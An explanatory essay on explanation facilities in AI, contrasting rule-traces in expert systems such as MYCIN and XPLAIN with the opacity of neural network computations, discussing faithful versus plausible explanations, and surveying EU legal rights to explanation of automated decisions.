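# Explanation Facilities in AI, and Why the Computations of Neural Networks Are Hard to Explain

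## What an explanation facility is, and what a neural network computes

An explanation facility is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions about how and why the system reached a decision. Researchers developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for expert systems, which are programs that apply a human specialist's rules. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which contain no written rules. A neural network computes its output through multiplications and additions, using numbers set during training. This difference affects how each kind of system can explain a decision.

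### An expert system's answer

An expert system stores knowledge about how specialists solve one type of problem and applies it to new cases. Most of that knowledge is in the form of rules. A rule has an IF part, which lists conditions, and a THEN part, which gives a conclusion. The knowledge base stores the rules. The inference engine is the program module that compares the IF parts with the known facts. When a rule's conditions hold, the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, and other rules can then use it.

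Dabrowski and Fong (1991), in *Guide to Expert System Building Tools for Microcomputers*, describe a small expert system that diagnoses a machine breakdown in a factory. An employee reports that a machine is smoking and that its generator light is on. One rule in the knowledge base reads: IF the machine is smoking, THEN it is overheating. Another reads: IF the generator light is on and the machine is overheating, THEN the generator has burned out. The inference engine applies both rules and prints the diagnosis. When the employee asks how the system reached it, the explanation facility prints the chain of inferences in reverse, starting with the diagnosis. It explains that the generator has burned out because the light is on and the machine is overheating, and that the machine is overheating because it is smoking.

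Dabrowski and Fong describe this as "playing back" the inferences. It takes little extra work, because a person wrote the rules in words, the engine had to find and apply them anyway, and the facility only has to print the ones it applied. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, which describes the facility of the medical expert system MYCIN, says that printing a rule is enough if the rule itself adequately shows why the system took the action. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also wanted a facility to explain much more than the route to a conclusion. A user should be able to ask why the system requested one piece of information, ignored another, or failed to reach a decision that the user expected.

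Builders of expert systems considered explanation facilities important. Dobbs and Saunders (1990), in *Explanation Generation in Expert Systems*, argue that people demand explanations from human experts before they trust them and will demand the same of programs. They add that engineers need the facility to find faults in the system, and that it can teach less experienced users. They also quote the view that a program without an explanation facility is not an expert system.

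### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of small computing units. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set it out, each unit takes some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products together with a constant called the bias:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A weight is a number, fixed by training, that sets how strongly one input or unit affects the next unit. The unit passes the weighted sum of its inputs, z, through a simple function, and the result is the unit's activation for that input. The most common and simplest such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as inputs. The layers between the input and the output are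 called hidden layers.

A network of three units is enough to show all of this at work. Imagine an accounts department that checks payments before any money leaves. A payment with both an order and an invoice on file is an ordinary purchase. A payment with neither might be a salary. A payment with only one of the two documents deserves a second look, since either a document has gone missing or somebody has made up a bill. The payment network has two inputs: x₁ is 1 if an order is on file and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if an invoice is on file and 0 if not. Its two hidden units and its output are

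h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

where an output of 1 means "send to review" and 0 means "let it pass". The arithmetic is that of a textbook network that Jurafsky and Martin take over from Goodfellow and colleagues; only the accounts department is new. Four inputs are possible:

| Order (x₁) | Invoice (x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | pass |
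| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | review |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | review |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | pass |

The network flags a payment when exactly one document is present. This function is "exclusive or", or XOR, and Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit with a threshold can compute it. Suppose one unit flags a payment whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. To compute XOR, it must flag a payment with either document alone, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and it must pass a payment with neither, so b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, hence w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the unit also flags a payment with both documents, which it should pass.

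So the network needs both the hidden layer and the ReLU. Without the ReLU, the network reduces to one weighted sum, (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂, which gives 2 instead of 0 for a payment with no documents.

When a payment comes in with an invoice and no order, the network outputs 1. If a clerk wants to know why, the only explanation available from the network is that h₁ was 1, h₂ was 0, and 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This is true and complete, but it is hardly what the clerk wanted. An expert system for the same job might contain the rule "IF an invoice is on file and no order is on file, THEN send the payment to review", and its explanation facility would print that rule. With the network, somebody has to work out from the table that h₁ counts the documents, that h₂ rises above zero only when both are there, and that the subtraction cancels the count in that case. This takes a minute with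 four rows, but the interpretation comes from the person who studied the table and is not contained anywhere in the network.

In the table, an order without an invoice and an invoice without an order produce the same pair of hidden activations, 1 and 0. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this merging makes the problem solvable for the output unit. It also means that from the hidden layer onwards the network has no information about which document was missing.

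### Where the weights come from

The weights in the payment network were chosen by hand, but training sets the weights in real networks. Training starts with arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates that direction for all the weights at once.

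Suppose the output weight that should be −2 has only reached −1 in training. For a payment with both documents, the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. If the error is measured as the squared difference, it is 1 and rises at a rate of 2 per unit increase in the weight, so the weight has to decrease. A step of one tenth of that rate moves the weight to −1.2, and the output falls to 0.8. Further steps on more examples, applied to all the weights together, reduce the error further.

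No one enters a reason at any point in this procedure. The weight ends up near −2 because values near −2 give small errors, and the training record contains no explanation of what the −2 stands for.

### The size of present language models

The payment network has nine adjustable numbers, six weights and three biases (two of which are zero). GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, of which roughly 32 billion are used to compute any one token (a word or piece of a word). Many leading commercial models have no published count. Each weight in use requires at least one multiplication, so the payment network needs six, while a model like Kimi K2 needs about 32 billion for a single token and nearly ten trillion for a 300-token answer. Language models also have parts that the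 payment network lacks, most importantly attention, which lets the computation at one token use activations from earlier tokens, but most of their computation is still weighted sums.

### One decision or the whole model

A user may ask why a system made a particular decision or how it makes decisions in general, and an answer to one question may be a poor answer to the other. Scott and colleagues wanted their facility to explain both what the system knows in general and what it did in a particular consultation. In an expert system, the facility can use the same rules for both purposes, printing either the rules that the engine applied in the case or all the rules that bear on a topic.

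An explanation of one decision by the payment network might be that the payment went to review because an invoice was on file without an order. An explanation of the whole model would be that the network flags every payment that has exactly one of the two documents. Someone who knows this general rule and the facts of a case can work out why the network made that decision, but can't work out the rule from one decision alone. They could easily conclude that the network flags every payment without an order, which is wrong for salaries because they have neither document and aren't flagged.

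For a network this small, the table of cases completely describes what the model does. But each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of rows, and with thirty inputs the table has more than a billion. This is why much of the work on neural networks explains only single decisions or single pieces of behaviour, and why it is worth checking whether an author claims to have explained a decision or a piece of behaviour.

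### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two, although an explanation can easily have one property without the other.

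Suppose the payment network flags the invoice without an order, and a text generator attached to it prints, "The amount is unusually high for this supplier." This explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful because the network has no input for the amount. A faithful explanation is that the inputs add up to one, so the first hidden unit is at 1 and the second at 0, and nothing cancels the 1. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems like this text generator, in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples of explanatory text. This training rewards text that resembles the examples, but it does not guarantee that the text matches the computation.

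The harm depends on what people do with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it leads the judge to trust the prediction more than is warranted. Better models have not eliminated the problem. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a readable and persuasive explanation can misdescribe how a language model reached its decision.

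An explanation can be more accurate than the invented amount without giving the full arithmetic. "The payment went to review because no order was on file" is partly right, since adding an order would have cleared the payment. But it is wrong as a general reason, because a payment with neither document also lacks an order and passes. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must be wrong for some inputs, and that researchers should ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. The payment network is a small exception because its entire computation fits on three lines and needs no approximation, but their argument seems hard to dispute for a network the size of a language model.

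People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by rating it, because their ratings measure plausibility, and if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

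Comparing outputs does not settle the matter either. Consider a second network for the same department:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

It gives the same output as the payment network in all four cases, but its first hidden unit is active only for an order without an invoice, and its second only for an invoice without an order. "One unit detects invoices that have no order" is therefore a faithful description of this network but not of the payment network, which counts documents and has the same values for both cases after its first step. Jacovi and Goldberg find that some existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They don't judge whether this assumption is correct, but these two networks are a counterexample to it as a general claim.

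A test of faithfulness therefore has to change something inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a blunt test from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), which replaces the model's weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, the method cannot have been explaining the model. The generator whose explanation cites the amount would fail this test if it worked from the payment's details alone, since it would print the same sentence whatever the weights were.

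## Tracing and justifying a decision made by rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system, in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and choose drugs against them. Its explanation facility began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's builders, added a command, RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this part of the project, the team then realized that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis, whose thesis program TEIRESIAS started from this work, replaced RULE with the commands WHY and HOW, which let a doctor move through the whole line of reasoning.

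### WHY, HOW and the history tree

The team wrote MYCIN's rules from 60 building blocks, or primitives. One primitive tests whether a property of an organism has a given value, and another records a conclusion. According to Scott and colleagues, each primitive has an English template with blanks, and the facility prints a rule by filling in that rule's names and values. Rule 009 reads roughly: IF the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and its shape is a coccus, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it is Neisseria. Because each template belongs to a primitive, a new rule made from the same primitives needs no new text.

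MYCIN reasons backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules whose THEN parts give an identity and tries them. If a rule has a condition that is still unknown, finding it out becomes a subgoal, which may have rules of its own. When no rule can supply a fact, the program asks the doctor. During the consultation it stores all of this in a history tree. Each entry holds a goal, the question asked or the rules tried, and whether each rule succeeded or which condition made it fail. A subgoal hangs below the rule that needed it. One branch of such a tree looks like this:

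- Goal: the identity of the organism (Rule 003)
  - Subgoal: the category of the organism (Rule 037)
    - Subgoal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital (question 15 to the doctor)

Scott and colleagues reproduce the consultation that produced this branch. MYCIN has asked 14 questions, and the fifteenth is whether the infection is hospital-acquired. The doctor types WHY. The facility goes one step up the tree, finds that Rule 037 depends on the answer, and prints that rule in two parts. The first part lists what the program has established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The second part gives what is still open. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

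The doctor types WHY again, and the facility goes up another step. The program needs the category because Rule 003 uses it to find the organism's identity. This blood culture came from a sterile source, so Rule 003 compares the organism with the members of its category and gives strong evidence (.9) for any that grow in air the same way it does.

The HOW command moves down the tree. Each statement in an answer is numbered, and the doctor can type HOW with a number to ask where that statement came from. For "facultative", the facility finds Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). For "gram-negative", it prints "You said so" and the question number, 11. Every chain of HOW questions ends with something the doctor told the program.

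### Why something did not happen

Doctors could also type questions in English. A simple program matched each question against a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 patterns, then passed it to a routine written for that type of question. Scott and colleagues wanted the facility to cover nine types. Doctors should be able to ask why the program requested a fact, ignored one, did not need one, or failed to reach a decision. They should also be able to ask how it made a decision, how it used a fact, and what it decided about a subproblem. During a consultation, they might ask what the program is doing now and how it will find something out.

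Questions about why the program did not make a decision are the hardest of these, because there is no recorded step to print. The facility answers them by finding every rule that could have produced the decision and reporting why each one did not. In one session the doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 033 could have concluded streptococcus, and the program never tried it because the rule requires a coccus and the program had already established that this organism was not one. When the doctor asks why not, the facility prints that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

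Another rule, Rule 112, did not run because it would have made the reasoning circular. The facility can print the circular chain. To find the organism's identity, the program needed to find an earlier organism with possibly the same identity. To do that, it needed the organism's response to oxygen, which required its category, and Rule 112 needed the identity to determine the category. An answer like this can be complete because the knowledge base contains every route by which MYCIN could have reached the conclusion.

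### Why this worked

MYCIN's trace, the ordered record of the steps that produced its decision, makes sense to a doctor because each step names something doctors already talk about, such as a gram stain or a family of bacteria. The steps are also few, so a doctor can get from a question about the hospital to the identity of the organism by asking WHY twice. The explanation facility takes its answers from the rules the program ran and the record of running them, so the answers are faithful, though they may be incomplete.

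A trace can be just as faithful but much harder to follow. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout describes the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that calculated doses of the heart drug digitalis. Its explanation facility translated the program's code into English. When a user asked how the program had checked the patient's thyroid, it printed that it had added myxedema (a thyroid disorder) to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added myxedema to a third list. The lists are internal bookkeeping that a doctor doesn't need. The one medical step, reducing the dose, appears only as the number 0.67. Swartout concludes that such explanations depend on how the programmer structured the code and on whether its names mean anything to the user.

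Programmers can avoid clumsy output by writing the explanations themselves and storing them as text. Swartout objects that they can then change the code without changing the text, so stored explanations, unlike those translated from the code, are not guaranteed to match it.

Even MYCIN cannot explain its certainty numbers. The doctor learns that Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic, but cannot ask why it was not .6 and .4. In another session the facility lists three rules that supported E. coli and shows the certainty after each one (.47, .55, .74). The doctor can see the total rise, but not why each rule carries the weight it does. The specialists who supplied the rules also supplied the numbers. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey, one of the facility's developers, adds that in many rules the number reflects both probability and how important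 it is to consider a disease when choosing treatment. A dangerous but unlikely infection may therefore get a higher number than its frequency would justify. The printed rule does not show how much each factor contributed.

### What a trace leaves out

Clancey found larger gaps when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The team had expected to reuse the explanation facility with little change. Clancey writes that the facility could do surprisingly little for a student.

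One of MYCIN's rules is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. A student who asks why can see the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. This is the rule's justification, the reason the step is sound. A trace records only that the program took the step. MYCIN could give correct advice without the justification, so nobody had put it in. The accounts department's rule about an invoice without an order also leaves out its justification, which is that somebody may have made up the bill.

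A doctor could not get a justification from the facility, however often they asked WHY. Clancey explains that the program translated WHY as a request for the rule that contained the current goal and the goal that rule served. In one consultation, repeated WHYs led from a question about the patient's general resistance to Rule 543, which connects corticosteroids with E. coli and two other bacteria in meningitis. The answers stopped there without giving the medical reason for the connection, which is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

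Besides helping to teach a rule, a justification helps a doctor decide when to break it. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline exists to prevent stained teeth can make an exception when a child has an infection that may be fatal and tetracycline is the drug that would work. MYCIN can't make that exception, and a doctor who has read only the rule has no basis for making it either.

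It is less clear how much justification is enough. The tetracycline rule can be explained by tooth discolouration, by the way the drug binds to bone, by the chemistry of that bond, and so on. Clancey argues that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches a concept they already have, which for this rule is probably tooth discolouration. A false explanation can still be useful. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey notes that research has discredited this explanation, but that it still helps students remember the rule.

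The other gap concerns strategy, the plan for ordering goals and questions. MYCIN asks about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason, though a student might reasonably look for one. The program tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the alcoholism rule is number 535 while the steroids rule is 543. An earlier version of Clancey's paper, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), describes this order as "fixed, but completely arbitrary".

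The order of conditions in a rule is often deliberate, but the rule does not record the reason for it. Rule 535 requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition comes first so that the program does not ask about a child's drinking. In print it looks like any other condition, so a reader could easily mistake being over 17 for evidence of the bacteria that the rule names.

Clancey responded by rebuilding the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which states general strategies as separate rules about how to use the medical ones. One strategic rule tells the program to pursue unusual causes of a disease, and it comes after the rule for common causes. The facility can therefore explain why the program asked a question when it did. The rebuilding took many hours with the doctors who had written the original rules, since only they could explain the purpose of each condition.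 The original problem also remains among the strategic rules, because the order of some of them expresses a further strategy that NEOMYCIN does not state. A student who kept asking why would eventually reach another unexplained choice.

### Keeping the reasons from which a program was written

A justification is difficult to recover later if nobody recorded it. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares an expert system to a cook following a recipe, who can bake a good cake without knowing why it contains baking powder. The person who devised the recipe knew why. Similarly, the programmer of an expert system has reasons for each step but writes down only the step.

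The Digitalis Advisor, for example, multiplies the digitalis dose by 0.75 if a patient's blood calcium is above 10 or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously. The facility can print that step but not the reason for it. The reason is that high calcium and digitalis both make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can set off a dangerous rhythm.

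Swartout's system, XPLAIN, captures the reasons by using a program called the Writer to write the expert system. The Writer uses two kinds of knowledge. The domain model holds facts, such as that high calcium and too much digitalis can each cause ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic and often fatal heart rhythm). The domain principles hold general methods, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a factor that makes the drug's harmful effects worse.

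The Writer starts with a single goal, to administer digitalis, and divides it into more specific goals until it reaches operations such as multiplication. The principle about harmful factors applies to one of the intermediate goals, anticipating toxicity. The principle contains a pattern that describes a finding that causes a dangerous change also caused by an excess of the drug. The Writer compares this pattern with the domain model, where high calcium and low potassium both match. For each match, it produces code that checks for the finding and reduces the dose. It also keeps the tree of goals that led to the code, which Swartout calls the refinement structure.

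When a doctor asks why the program is reducing the dose, the facility looks up the current step in this tree and finds the goal, the principle and the medical facts behind it. The Writer used those same facts to produce the step, so the justification explains how the step came to be in the program and is not just a plausible story added later. However, the finished program does not consult the facts when it runs. Some things also stay unexplained, including the built-in operations at the bottom of the tree, such as multiplication, though few doctors will ask about those.

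Separating facts from methods also makes the methods easier to reuse. Swartout reports that most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given a different domain model. XPLAIN used this approach to rewrite major portions of the Digitalis Advisor. However, somebody has to supply the facts and principles in a form from which a program can write another program, and that is much more work than typing in the rule about calcium.

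### Causal rules and the choice of detail

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, put the medical reasons into the rules. Their experimental program uses causal links such as "increased bone breakdown causes high blood calcium", so a trace of its steps is also an explanation of the disease. But that explanation may be far too long or unsuited to the reader.

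Their program uses arithmetic to select which steps to print. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10, and each concept has a score for complexity and another for importance. By default, the program prints the concepts whose complexity is between the user's expertise and two points above it. It also prints the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise.

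Suppose a user asks how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. If the user is at level 3, the program prints two links: the gland raises the calcium in the blood, and this causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program raises the upper limit on complexity by two and adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine as intermediate steps. A user at level 6 sees the cells that break down the bone. Blood calcium, with a complexity of 3, is too simple for this user, but the program keeps it because its importance is 8.

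Leaving out steps makes an explanation less complete, and the program composes the shortened links specifically for the explanation. These links still summarise the program's chain of reasoning, and a user can ask for the omitted steps. Wallis and Shortliffe insist that explanations must adequately represent the program's reasoning, although that reasoning need not be the same as an expert's.

Causal rules also let a program partly explain why an inference is uncertain. In an unborn child, the destruction of red blood cells raises the level of bilirubin, a product of their breakdown, in the fluid around the child. A doctor reasons in the other direction, from the bilirubin to the destroyed cells. When asked why this inference is uncertain, the program prints that destroyed cells almost certainly raise the bilirubin level, but that blood from the mother could also have raised it, either after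 an injury or after an earlier needle test. This is better than a certainty number alone because the doctor now knows what else to check for.

The program cannot derive the number itself. Bayes' rule gives the probability of cause i as

P(causeᵢ | effect) = P(effect | causeᵢ) P(causeᵢ) / Σⱼ P(effect | causeⱼ) P(causeⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the possible causes. If there were only two causes, equally common and equally likely to raise the bilirubin, each would have a probability of one half however reliable the forward links were. The calculation needs to know how common each cause is, and Wallis and Shortliffe point out that doctors seldom have those figures and that they vary from place to place. So the program takes the number from an expert, as MYCIN did. Part of the explanation about bilirubin is also stored text that the builder typed in, which brings back Swartout's worry that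 text and program may drift apart.

### Building a separate explanation

Most builders of expert systems offered no explanation beyond the trace. Tong reported in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* (1990) that almost all commercial expert system shells (packages to which the buyer adds the rules) explained their decisions the way MYCIN did. Wick and Thompson argue in *Reconstructive Explanation* that a detailed trace suits the engineers who maintain a system, but that its users often need the reasoning in a substantially different order, with additional information to support the result. They propose treating explanation as a problem of its own. In reconstructive explanation, a separate process uses the conclusion, the original line of reasoning, and further knowledge of the subject to work out a new line of reasoning for the user.

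In the machine breakdown from the previous section, for example, the trace runs from smoke to overheating, and from overheating and the generator light to a burned-out generator. A reconstructive program might start from the diagnosis and print that a burned-out generator no longer supplies current, which turns on the warning light, and that its scorched wiring gives off the smoke. A mechanic would probably prefer this version because it shows how the diagnosis accounts for both symptoms. But the expert system has no rules about current or wiring and took none of these steps.

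The objection to reconstructive explanation is that it gives up faithfulness. Suppose the first rule is wrong, and the program infers overheating whenever the machine has stopped. The machine then stops and smokes, the generator light comes on, and the program correctly diagnoses a burned-out generator, but only by luck. An engineer who reads the trace can see that the program inferred overheating because the machine had stopped, and can correct the rule. The reconstruction gives the same sound argument about current and wiring as before, so the error stays in the knowledge base, and the next machine that stops with its generator light on may get a new generator it does not need.

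Doctors also explain their decisions by reconstruction. Clancey found that they often could not say why a rule they followed was correct. They tended to go straight from the findings to a diagnosis, then used a causal argument to check that everything fitted. Such an argument is still useful because it can show that the diagnosis makes medical sense, and if no good argument can be found, that is a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

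So a reconstruction may justify the conclusion well but describe poorly how the program reached it. Its accuracy as a description depends on how much of the original reasoning it preserves, which a user can't tell from the finished text alone. A program that prints a reconstruction should therefore label it as an argument for the conclusion and keep the trace available, since only the trace would have exposed the faulty rule.

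## What an explanation has to show, and to whom

In the machine breakdown, the engineer needed the trace because it exposed a faulty rule, while a mechanic would probably have preferred the reconstruction. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of work on explanation facilities, Southwick (1991) adds persuasion to the purposes of winning trust, finding faults and teaching, because a good explanation may convince users to accept a conclusion they did not expect. All four are purposes of people who use or build the system. But someone affected by the decision may never use the system, and may want an explanation to help them contest the decision.

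### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a short formula:

score = income in thousands of euros − 10 × missed payments in the past two years + 2 × years at the current address

The bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant earns 48,000 euros, has one missed payment on record and moved house a year ago. Her score is 48 − 10 + 2 = 40, and the bank refuses the loan.

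A loan officer has to sign the refusal and wants to check it first. He needs to know which facts went into the score and which did not. The formula has no term for savings, so if he knows the applicant has 30,000 euros in the bank, he has a good reason to overrule it.

The applicant wants to contest the refusal. She most needs to know that the bank counted a missed payment, because she may be the only person who knows that she paid that bill on time. Without that entry, she would have scored 50 and received the loan. If the record is right, she will want to know what would change the result. Either an income of 58,000 euros or five more years at the same address would be enough.

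An analyst at the bank who wants to repair the system needs many cases and their outcomes. Suppose people who have recently moved repay their loans as reliably as everyone else. Then the fault lies in awarding 2 points per year of residence, and an explanation of this one refusal won't reveal it, because the arithmetic in each case is correct.

A trainee who hopes to learn about lending from the formula needs its justification, such as the reason one missed payment should offset 10,000 euros of income. The formula doesn't include that reason, just as MYCIN's tetracycline rule didn't include its own justification, the drug's effect on teeth.

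Finally, the bank may only want to persuade the applicant to accept the refusal. A courteous letter about responsible lending might do that better than any of the explanations above, and it would give her nothing to dispute. Southwick warns about explanations that leave a user happy with a conclusion but without the information needed to refute it. He proposes judging an explanation by whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it, and the letter would not help the applicant do either.

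### Criteria that pull against each other

William Swartout, who built XPLAIN, and Johanna Moore set out five criteria for explanation facilities in *Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems* (1993):

- Fidelity: the property that later writers call faithfulness.
- Understandability: the user can follow it, which depends on its vocabulary, its level of detail and what the user already knows.
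- Sufficiency: the system has enough knowledge to answer the questions that users ask.
- Low construction overhead: the facility adds little to the work of building the system, or repays that work later, for instance by making the system easier to maintain.
- Efficiency: the facility does not slow the system down.

MYCIN's explanation facility had high fidelity and low overhead but poor sufficiency. XPLAIN improved on MYCIN's sufficiency but had much higher overhead.

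Fidelity and understandability conflict as a system grows. The loan formula has three terms, and the bank could print them all. Suppose it had 300, and the applicant lost 10 points for the missed payment, 8 for her address and 0.05 for each of the other 298. A letter naming only the two largest factors would be easy to follow, but it would leave out 14.9 of the points she lost, more than she lost for the missed payment. The bank could give a faithful explanation by listing all 300, but she probably wouldn't finish reading it.

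How much an explanation should leave out depends on the reader, so Wallis and Shortliffe's program adjusted the detail to the user's expertise. This makes explanations easier to understand but creates more to check. If the bank sends one version to the applicant and another to the loan officer, each leaves out different things, and somebody has to make sure that neither is misleading.

### Why this rather than that

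People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. This was one of the main findings of Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which reviewed research on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. The person asking often doesn't state the foil.

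Changing the foil can change the right answer. The payment network flags a payment that has an invoice but no order. If a clerk asks why it flagged this payment rather than passing it like an ordinary purchase, the answer is that the order is missing. The missing order doesn't explain why the network didn't pass the payment like a salary, because a salary has no order either. The answer to that question is that the payment has an invoice. Both answers are faithful to the same three lines of arithmetic, so a facility that receives only the word "why" cannot determine which one the clerk needs.

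Miller also found that people expect a good explainer to pick, from an event's long history of causes, the one or two that matter for the question. The foil helps with this, because the explainer can leave out whatever the two cases have in common. A contrastive answer can therefore be short without being false, which eases the conflict between fidelity and understandability.

A contrastive explanation doesn't remove the conflict between the bank's interests and the applicant's, because somebody still chooses the foil, the case used for comparison. The bank could compare the refused applicant with an approved colleague who has the same salary but no missed payments, which makes the missed payment the reason for the refusal. It could also compare her with an approved neighbour who has the same record but has lived in the street for ten years, which makes her recent move the reason. The bank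 can therefore choose the comparison that avoids a reason it would rather not discuss.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by automated means alone. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this required, and the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

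An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard the case, the score Dun & Bradstreet sent her suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy.

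The Vienna court appointed an expert to decide what CK should receive. The expert asked that she be given her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. So that she could check all this, the expert also asked for a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before hers and the six months after.

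The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this duty. A company can't avoid this duty by claiming that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. For the refused loan, the bank might write that the applicant would have received the money if they had no missed payment on record.

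The Court used the words "actually applied" to require faithfulness. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the result that lost CK the contract, even if the result sent to her was different.

However, telling people what would have changed the result only partly meets that requirement. The first section described a second network that gives the same output as the payment network in all four cases but computes it differently. Any question about what would have changed the result has the same answer for both networks. That answer is enough for somebody who wants to contest a decision, but it reveals little about the network's procedure.

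The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule generally denied access in such cases, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR. CK may therefore have to rely on an official to confirm that the explanation she receives is true.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, says the right holds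 even when a human takes part in the decision. If the loan officer really weighs the case himself, the applicant may lose her right under the GDPR but still have one under the AI Act.

Article 86 is already in force, although the EU has postponed the main rules on high-risk systems for credit scoring and similar uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain those rules, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, has no special date for that chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies.

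The right's practical effect before December 2027 is less certain. It covers only high-risk systems, and most of Article 6, which defines them, has been postponed. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when those rules start to apply, unless the design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a deadline in 2030. A bank with an existing scoring model could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until it significantly changes the model's design. The wording supports that argument, though a court might reject it.

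### The reasons an American lender must give

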